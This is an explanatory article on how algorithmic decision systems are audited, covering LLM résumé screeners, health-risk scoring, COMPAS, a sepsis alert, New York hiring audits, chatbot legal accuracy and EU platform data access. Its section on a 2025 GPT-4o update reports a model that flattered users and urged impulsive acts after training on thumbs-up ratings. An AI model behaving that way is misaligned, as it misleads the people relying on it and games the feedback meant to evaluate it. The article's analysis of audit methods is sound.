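Judges who read only the fourth sentence of the summary were the least consistent, but no racial group was meaningfully disadvantaged overall, so comparing group averages would not have revealed the inconsistency. Few employers, however, would show a judge only one of the four sentences. GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent when it read the whole summary than when it read the résumé itself.

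The reruns also weaken the case for calling this bias. Among the applicants whose fourth sentence changed a lot with the name, 72% to 88% also had large changes when the name stayed the same, so most of the instability came from cases that the models handled erratically anyway. That is unfair to an applicant whose chances depend on luck, but it isn't racial discrimination and needs a different remedy. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each case twice and sending the unstable ones to a person, which doesn't require knowing the applicants' race.

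### What a name signals

A correspondence audit measures the effect of a name, which may differ from the effect of race. Names also suggest social class, and some are more familiar than others. When Morla and colleagues asked two models whether the people behind their test names were born abroad, the answer was yes in 70% and 100% of ratings for Hispanic names, and in at most 10% for Black and white names. A screener that marks down Hispanic names may therefore be reacting to presumed immigration status. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring social class from names, but that result may not hold for language models.

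It hardly matters to an applicant called Lakisha which association with her name kept her from getting an interview, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know how the screener treats a Black applicant called Emily.

A model's unusual response to a single name can also distort a comparison. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) used two names for each group in part of its audit. One model, gemma3 12B, seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of white men. Nearly all of this difference came from one name. The model rated other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on a ten-point scale, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the auditors could have mistaken the model's response to his name for a difference between groups.

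Real applications contain more clues than a name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six groups. They varied names, pronouns, club memberships, languages and descriptive words, so a woman might be a "people manager" and a man a "technical lead". Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

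GPT-4o-mini was one of these models, although it had favoured women in Gao and colleagues' audit. A follow-up with 300 résumés helps explain the difference. Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptive words between the male and female versions to measure their effect separately from that of the name, title and pronouns. When GPT-4o-mini acted as an ordinary recruiter, the male-coded words raised its estimate by about 1%, but a male name, title and pronouns had no significant effect. For DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral in the same role, both kinds of clue raised the estimate. An audit that changed only the names would have missed all of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and part of it for the other three models.

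Including more clues makes the applications more realistic but the results harder to interpret, because a "technical lead" may have different skills from a "people manager". The clues may also not work as intended. In a check on 504 versions, models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arab ones at least 98.5% of the time, but the white ones only 8% of the time, mostly answering that the race was unclear. Comparing Black and white versions in that study was therefore closer to comparing applicants whose race was obvious with applicants whose race was unclear.

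### Other tasks and a full hiring process

Results from hiring don't necessarily apply to other decisions. Doctors in the United States treat the pain of minority patients less than that of white patients, and Young and Matthews tested whether language models do the same. They ran 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 invented cases, stating the patient's race and sex in some prompts and only suggesting them through a name in others. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. For rated pain, the results ruled out a gap of one point on the ten-point scale in every comparison. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and the first part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

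The choice of model made far more difference than the patient's identity. On the same cases, a white man received the higher of two opioid doses in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. An audit that finds no bias in one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will treat patients, even if neither is biased.

A trial run also showed that a detail in a case can easily stop a test from detecting bias. The first version of six cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating before the main tests.

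Hiring audits leave out even more of the real decision. Gao and colleagues gave the models a job title but no description of the job, and the wording of an advertisement can strongly affect the results. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), models that saw an explicit racial label favoured non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. Realistic details about the company can also bring out a bias that bare prompts don't show. An audit that uses one fixed advertisement may find no bias, or a bias in one direction, when a different advertisement would have shown the opposite bias.

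One-word answers lose information too. If a screener scores Daniel 90 and Danielle 81, and accepts anyone above 50, both get a "yes". But an employer with 2,000 applications for 40 jobs can't interview everyone above 50, so it would rank the applicants, and those nine points could decide who gets an interview. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested a program that ranks candidates by how closely their résumés match a job description (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). Adding clues about characteristics such as sex, age or disability left the scores and shortlists within the limits the researchers had set. Some measures of the ranking were borderline, but one of those results was for the neutral résumés, so a borderline result isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

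Keita and colleagues' simulation had no vacancy, budget, competing applicants or interviews, and a model's salary estimate is not an offer. Morla and colleagues call their benchmark a screening test to run before a system goes into use, and warn against treating a pass as proof of fairness.

Matching is the method's main strength, but it also limits what an audit can find. Matched applicants have the same work history, so a screener that penalises gaps in employment will give Daniel and Danielle the same score. If more of the women who actually apply have taken time off to raise children, the screener will still reject more women. An auditor needs the records of real applicants to find that disparity.

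## Records of real decisions and their outcomes

Hospitals, courts and lenders keep records on the people they make decisions about, and an auditor can match each decision to what later happened to the person. The auditor can then learn things that invented résumés can't show, such as whether patients with the same risk score turned out to be equally ill. O'Neil prefers this kind of evidence for that reason. But someone has to choose which later event counts as the outcome, and some people's outcomes are never recorded.

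### Equal scores, unequal illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, using a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

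The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score, who should have been equally ill if the score measured medical need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at a given score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. These readings are a useful check because a count of diagnoses depends on how often someone sees a doctor, and it understates the difference if doctors miss more of Black patients' illnesses.

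The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

The problem was using cost as a stand-in for need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to incur the same costs and get the same score.

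They made two estimates of the size of the problem, which are easy to confuse. First they simulated a programme with no racial gap in illness at the cut-off, by replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it until the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. In this simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

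The second exercise was closer to something a company could do. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, again leaving out race, and varied only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
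|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw from the same risk bands.

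The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then planned a better version for a future release. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues wrote in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) that the wider field had still made few substantial efforts to correct bias in the underlying health data, as opposed to the models.

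Finding this fault and designing a remedy did not require interpreting the software's internal computations, but it did require more than inputs and outputs. The researchers also knew what the software was built to predict, which is outside-the-box access, and had data on the patients' later health and costs.

### COMPAS and two standards of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases they checked. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk, and counted a defendant as a reoffender if a new offence led to a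 jail booking within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher scores among people with no new arrest | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low scores among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrests among people with higher scores | 63.0% | 59.1% |

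ProPublica stressed that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk, and that COMPAS rated a larger share of white reoffenders than Black reoffenders as low risk.

*Response to ProPublica*, by the tool's developer, Northpointe, rejected the finding of racial bias. Its defence rested on how often defendants with higher scores were arrested again, which was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge could therefore read a higher score in much the same way for both groups.

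The two sides also argued over the data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* admits to errors in four of 10,985 records in one analysis, too few to affect the result. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a bigger mistake. The data set included too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake inflates the last line of the table, which mixes reoffenders with everyone else, but it has little effect on ProPublica's two error rates, because each is calculated from only one of those groups.

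Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. For any tool that sorts people into higher and lower risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of higher-risk people who reoffend.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
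- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend whom the tool rates higher risk.

The formula follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,200 people have base rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3, so the tool satisfies Northpointe's standard and misses the same share of reoffenders. The first group has 600 reoffenders, and the tool gives 420 of them a higher score. These 420 are 60% of everyone with a higher score, so another 280 people have a higher score and don't reoffend. In total, 600 people in this group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 280/600, or 47%. The second group has 360 reoffenders, of whom 252 get a higher score, along with 168 people who don't reoffend. But 840 people in this group don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 168/840, or 20%.

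If base rates differ between groups and PPV is the same, the false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal across the groups, unless the tool never wrongly rates anyone higher risk. The recorded base rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable for a tool that met Northpointe's standard.

A developer can still choose which measure differs between the races. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while keeping PPV equal, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. The developer could instead let PPV differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each race. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their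 race, which may be illegal.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a test of fairness. Even perfectly accurate scores can fail this test. Suppose everyone's true chance of reoffending is either 60% or 20%, and a tool estimates each person's chance correctly and flags those at 60%. If three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other are at 60%, the base rates are 50% and 30%, but the false positive rates are 60% and 14%.

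An innocent person has an interest in avoiding punishment, however accurate the scores are. Chouldechova calculates that if a higher score brings a longer sentence, Black defendants who don't reoffend will serve more time on average than white defendants who don't. The gap is the length of the extra sentence multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra sentence of one year, it comes to about two and a half months. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, and there a false positive is more of a benefit than a harm.

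A court can't determine from the Broward County records which of these standards to use. The choice depends on what a higher score leads to and who should bear the harm from mistakes. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. An auditor should therefore choose the standard before seeing the results, or publish all three percentages. ProPublica printed the figures that favoured Northpointe, so readers could check both arguments.

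### A sepsis alert in a new hospital

A tool that was accurate in its developer's tests may be less accurate at another hospital, because patients and working habits differ. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model with data from three health systems and included it in software that hundreds of American hospitals used. The model's details were proprietary.

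In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They didn't need its formula, because they could compare the scores it had produced during 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 with whether patients developed sepsis, which happened in 2,552 of those stays.

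Such a model can be measured by how often it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported between 76% and 83%, but the result in Michigan was 63%. At an alert threshold hospitals could use, the model would have raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who developed sepsis.

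Doctors would have learned nothing new from many of those alerts. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases. For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, that figure is more useful than the overall accuracy, because an alert can't speed up treatment that has already begun. It doesn't show how many of the 183 patients an alert would have helped.

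Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before they use it. Differences in how the two sides defined sepsis may also explain part of the gap in accuracy. Neither point helps a hospital that used the model as supplied and relied on the published accuracy. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. The Michigan results describe the old version, so they are not evidence about what hospitals use today. Hospitals still have reason to test models locally, since any model can lose accuracy when it is used on new patients.

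### Outcomes nobody sees

Every hospital patient in these studies had a later health record, whatever score they received. Hiring and lending decisions are harder to audit because the decision determines whose outcome can be observed. Of the 2,000 applicants for 40 accounting jobs, 1,960 never do the work, so the employer can't know how well they would have done it. If the screener wrongly marks down people with gaps in their careers, the employer will hire few of them, and its files will contain little evidence of the mistake. Retraining the screener on the records of people it helped to select may then preserve the error.

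Suppose a bank gets 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. It lends to 800 people in the first group and 600 in the second, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay. By the standard Northpointe used, the bank treats both groups alike. An auditor also wants to know what share of the reliable applicants in each group the bank rejected. Any number of the 200 rejected applicants in the first group might have repaid, so that share could be anywhere from 0% to 22%. In the second group it could be anywhere from 0% to 43%. The auditor therefore can't tell from the records which group's reliable applicants were rejected more often.

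Auditors can narrow these ranges, though each method has a cost:

- The bank can lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. This gives the cleanest answer, but the bank will lose money on some of the loans, and a court can hardly release dangerous defendants to improve its data.
- If chance decides which loan officer handles a file, the auditor can compare strict officers with lenient ones. The lenient officers' borrowers include people whom a strict officer would have refused. Nothing is learned about applicants whom every officer refuses.
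- The auditor can look for the rejected applicants' loans from other banks, although those loans may have had different terms.

The recorded outcome can also be wrong. COMPAS is meant to predict crime, but the records are of arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many offenders are never identified. Someone who got a higher score, committed another burglary and escaped arrest counts as a false positive. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in the other, both ProPublica's comparison and Northpointe's may be misleading, and more records of the same kind would not fix this.

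The decision may also change the outcome. A defendant in jail has few chances to commit a burglary, and a patient whom doctors treat early may never become seriously ill, as with the asthmatic patients in Caruana's pneumonia study. In the health-care study, the programme might have improved the health of the patients with the highest scores, so the researchers ran several checks to rule out a large effect before they used health as their measure.

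### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known law on audits of hiring tools, requires audits that cover much less than the studies above. Metaxa, speaking to Penn Engineering, calls it the first law to require audits. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must publish a bias audit done by an independent auditor less than a year before they use the tool. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but doesn't have to consider how well anyone later did the job.

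The main measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, it is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For a tool that gives scores, the city's rules instead use the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. Suppose the résumé screener scores 1,200 men and 800 women, and 660 men and 340 women score above the median. The rates are 55% and 42.5%, so the impact ratio for women is 42.5/55, or 0.77. That fails the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes the ratio has complied and can keep using the screener.

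The median is also a poor cutoff when jobs are scarce. An employer with 40 vacancies might interview only the 100 highest-scoring applicants. If 85 of them are men and 15 are women, 7.1% of the men and 1.9% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.26. The published ratio, which is based on the median, could still be 0.77.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer whose tool has a poor impact ratio has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it, so the published ratios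 are unlikely to be typical of the tools in use. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with people involved in the audits, reported that the law's vague definitions left the industry to decide much of what the law meant, and that auditors had trouble getting data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the right office. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. It is hard to blame the impact ratio for this record, because most companies would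 not have published a better measure either.

### A lawsuit and a gap in medical follow-up

Lawsuits are another way to get the records. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who had applied without success for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software, sued Workday for discrimination. Workday denies the claims. It argued that employers make the hiring decisions, but in 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In 2025 the court let older applicants pursue the age claims together.

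Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. They describe the case as the first of its kind to target algorithmic hiring decisions broadly. The ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminates. To test that, the parties need evidence from real applications. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so a lack of records is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the experts will have to agree on which applicants were comparable, and they will have no job performance data for the people who were turned down.

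Medicine has a stronger tradition of following people up, but the public documents for AI devices seldom report follow-up studies. In the review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 9% of approved devices had a prospective follow-up study in their documents. A prospective study sets out what it will measure before the results come in, so the manufacturer can't pick a flattering outcome afterwards. Some manufacturers may follow patients without mentioning it in these documents, but a hospital reading the documents for the other 91% has no such study to rely on and, as in Michigan, would have to compare the device's output with its own patients' records.

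## Watching systems in public use

A hospital can check a sepsis alert against its patients' records, but nobody keeps a comparable record for someone who asks a chatbot about abortion law or watches recommended videos. Auditors of public systems therefore need other evidence. They can send scripted questions, run automated accounts that imitate users, ask real users to donate their data, or work from the provider's logs.

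The choice of method determines what an auditor can learn about an event such as Romania's 2024 presidential election. Hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seem to have given some candidates an unfair boost, according to *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026). An auditor might want to know how much TikTok's recommendations contributed to that boost.

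An auditor of TikTok's recommendations could open 200 accounts with the same stated age and location. The auditor would use half to watch one candidate's videos to the end and half to skip them, then record the next 500 videos recommended to each account. Since the groups differ only in whether those videos were watched or skipped, a large difference between their feeds would show how the system responds to that choice. Accounts used identically can still get different feeds, so the auditor needs many of them. The sample size is 200 accounts, not 100,000 videos, because the videos in one feed are closely related.

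Automated accounts can't show how many Romanians saw the candidate, because real viewers don't follow a script. The auditor could instead ask real viewers to download and donate their viewing histories, or to install a browser extension that records their feeds. But a donated history reflects both the platform's choices and the user's. If a tenth of someone's videos featured the candidate, TikTok may have promoted him or the viewer may have searched for him. Automated accounts that replay donated histories can help separate these causes.

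| Method | What the auditor sees | Whom it represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted questions | Answers that the auditor can mark | Nobody in particular, unless the questions are a sample of real ones | Follow-up questions, users' past chats, how often people ask |
| Automated accounts | How a feed responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour | Imaginary users | How many real users behave that way |
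| Donated data | What real people typed, watched and saw | Volunteers | People who refuse, and anything that donors delete first |
| Provider's logs | Recorded queries, responses and clicks | All users of that service | What people believed or did afterwards |

Results from scripted questions and automated accounts also depend on who the user appears to be. According to leaked documents described in KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* (2026), Meta forbids its chatbots to give underage users advice about sexual health, though Meta disputes this. If the report is right, an auditor who uses only adult accounts would miss the restriction. Location can matter too, so Mejova, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Google Search Advertising after Dobbs v. Jackson*, audited abortion advertisements on Google Search across US states.

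### Marking chatbots on abortion law

Metaxa's group used scripted questions in its 2026 audit of chatbots' answers about US abortion law. Accuracy averaged about 78% but was much lower for states with more restrictions. Penn Engineering quotes Metaxa calling this a "double burden".

An earlier pilot by the same group, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, found the opposite pattern. Encarnación and Metaxa put six questions based on Reddit posts to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, three times for each of three states. They also asked four of the questions in yes-or-no form. The yes-or-no answers were most often correct for Alabama, which has a total ban. They were correct half the time for Pennsylvania and least often for New Jersey, which has no restrictions.

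The pilot was small, with 24 yes-or-no answers per state, and it used older models. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the difference. Three of the four questions asked about waiting periods, and the other asked whether there were restrictions on ending a pregnancy. A chatbot that tended to say yes would do well on these questions in Alabama and badly in New Jersey. Asking whether someone can get an abortion at 20 weeks would reverse this pattern. An auditor can check for this by asking each question in two forms, one where the correct answer is yes and one where it is no.

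One question asked whether a person has to wait to get a D&C, a procedure that doctors use for abortions and for other purposes. The prompt told the chatbot to answer only yes or no, but the researchers marked both answers wrong and accepted only a refusal to answer without more information. The result is weak evidence of what a user would learn from an ordinary, longer reply.

Of the 108 longer replies, 34% contained false or misleading information, such as a 24-hour waiting period that New Jersey doesn't have, and 45% left out something relevant. New Jersey, which had the worst results for correctness, had the best for completeness because it has few rules to leave out. Only two of the incomplete replies were about New Jersey, compared with 25 about Pennsylvania.

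Deciding whether a legal answer is correct also takes judgement. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) turned 100 Reddit posts into short legal problems and asked three models which law applied in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The error rate varied significantly with the city. When two lawyers marked the same 201 answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 out of 1. The researchers ran each question ten times and marked only the most common answer, but a real user gets one answer, which may be less common and less reliable.

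A broader definition of failure can more than double the failure rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study of four chatbots' answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

### How the answer key changes the count

Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tested how often a model gives one state's rule as the answer for another. The questions were about income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 153 questions, covering three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Each model answered every question twice, and Feng counted a wrong-state error only if both answers gave the same number.

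The simplest rule counts any wrong answer that equals another state's current limit as a wrong-state error. By that rule, Claude made 37 wrong-state errors and GPT made 47. But one of Claude's answers for Oklahoma, 41% of the federal poverty level, matched both Iowa's current limit and Oklahoma's limit from 2018, so it may be a mix-up between states or an outdated figure.

Feng therefore added each state's own limits since 2018 to the answer key, along with each current limit under a second reporting convention, which treats a 5-point income allowance differently. Answers that matched any of these limits or a common federal threshold no longer counted as wrong-state errors. With the models' answers unchanged, the totals fell to 10 for Claude and 25 for GPT, and then to 8 and 15 when Feng also excluded matches to any other number in the state's own records.

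An outdated limit is still wrong for someone applying today, but a developer would have to fix it differently from confusion between states. The answer key can also change the total number of errors. Feng did not count an answer as an error if it was correct under the other reporting convention. Counting those answers would raise repeated errors from 51 to 62 for Claude and from 62 to 68 for GPT. Neither model could search the web in this test, so the counts don't describe chatbots that can.

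Courts and legislatures keep changing abortion law, so an auditor needs a dated answer key to tell whether a chatbot is a month out of date or has invented a rule.

### From wrong answers to people

Penn Engineering says the group used pregnancy data by state and week for its estimate of 1.3 million people, but doesn't give the formula. The simplest method would be to multiply the number of pregnant people in each state and week by the share of wrong answers and add up the results.

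A rough check suggests the group did something else. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year. Allowing for pregnancies that end early, around three million people are pregnant on any given day. If each asked one question and 22% of the answers were wrong, about 660,000 people would get a wrong answer. To reach 1.3 million, the error rate would have to average about 43%, not far below the 56% in North Dakota, the state with the least accurate answers. The 78% average counts every state equally, so weighting the states by population would change the result, but probably not by enough to reach 1.3 million.

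The group may have counted everyone who would get at least one wrong answer when asking several questions. With three unrelated questions and an error rate of 22%, that would be 53% of people. It may also have used a whole year's pregnancies.

Metaxa calls the estimate extremely conservative, but it could be that high only if nearly every pregnant person, or many other people, asked a chatbot about abortion law. Encarnación and Metaxa cite a 2024 survey in which one in six adults used language models for important searches, such as looking up medical information. If pregnant people did so at the same rate, the estimate would fall from 1.3 million to about 220,000, and many of those people would never ask about abortion.

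Other facts suggest a higher number. Partners, parents and friends ask questions too, and search engines now show AI-written summaries to people who never open a chatbot. After the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022, searches for abortion-related terms rose by 42% in states with immediate bans compared with states that protect access, so more people may be asking in the states where the chatbots are least accurate. The 1.3 million is best read as the number of people who would be at risk if they asked.

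*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), based on 18 interviews, reports that participants frequently made health decisions using only what a chatbot had told them. The interviews show that this happens, but 18 are too few to show how common it is, and other people may ignore a wrong answer or check it elsewhere. When someone does rely on a wrong answer, the harm depends on what the error is. A woman who wrongly believes that abortion is illegal in her state may give up on having one or make a needless journey, while one who wrongly believes it is legal may lose time she needed to travel to another state.

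A chatbot can pass an audit of legal accuracy and still mislead people in other ways. For example, Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* found that chatbots told women to call an anti-abortion hotline that promotes an unproven and potentially dangerous treatment.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT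 had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had tested the update on mathematics, coding and conversation. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered answers about suicide and health. Staff had tried the model by hand, and OpenAI had given it to a small number of users in a trial. Most of the test results looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial seemed to like it.

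None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and people who enjoy flattery may well give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, which it believes helped cause the problem, so the model was being judged partly by a signal that may have made it worse. The hospital software that used cost as a stand-in for illness had a similar fault, since it looked accurate when judged by cost.

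The failure is weak evidence against behavioural testing in general, because a simple test could probably have caught the flattery. For example, an auditor could show the model a bad business plan, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would let such problems block a release, even when user trials looked good.

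Some of the problem would be harder to find with scripted questions. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse. An auditor who starts every test with a blank account, as Encarnación and Metaxa did, can't detect that. OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, even though it could see its own logs.

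### What providers leave out

In its account of the episode, OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations contained the flattery or how many people acted on it. The company could estimate the number of conversations from its logs, but the logs would rarely show what users did after closing the app.

Outsiders have the same difficulty with other figures that providers publish. They can't break down OpenAI's low estimate of political bias in ChatGPT's responses by topic or country without access to the underlying conversations. Metaxa's group would have needed to know how many people in each state ask about abortion law, and what they type. Even an auditor with access to the logs would have to use software to find the relevant conversations, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that such filtering adds errors.

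### The right to platform data in Europe

Before the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers could get this sort of data only if a platform volunteered it, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator. Platforms had also been cutting back the access they gave. Goanta and Iamnitchi mention X's high fees, Meta's closure of its CrowdTangle tool, and a TikTok research service that was incomplete and buggy.

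Article 40 of the act now lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. They apply to a national regulator, which checks the request before it goes to the platform. For public data, they apply directly to the platform, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to consider that route first.

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened, for data about TikTok and the Romanian election. They wanted public posts that were hard to collect and information only TikTok had, including posts users had reported, shares outside the platform and internal moderation guidelines. They could have learned little of this from automated accounts or donated histories.

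In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the request because it failed five of seven requirements. The team had not proved that its members qualified as researchers, partly because it had sent documents in the wrong language. It also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its data security, its reasons for wanting the data and what it would publish. The request failed even though two team members had taken part in a trial of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that they had treated a legal procedure like a grant application, and they advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They still support strict safeguards for such sensitive data.

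The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, on subjects including illegal content, advertising and AI features. The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained any data. The Commission has been quicker to enforce the duty to share public data, and has fined X.

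Researchers have to justify a request for data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the European Commission's detailed rules allow these to be incomplete. Researchers may request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they first have to work out that it exists.

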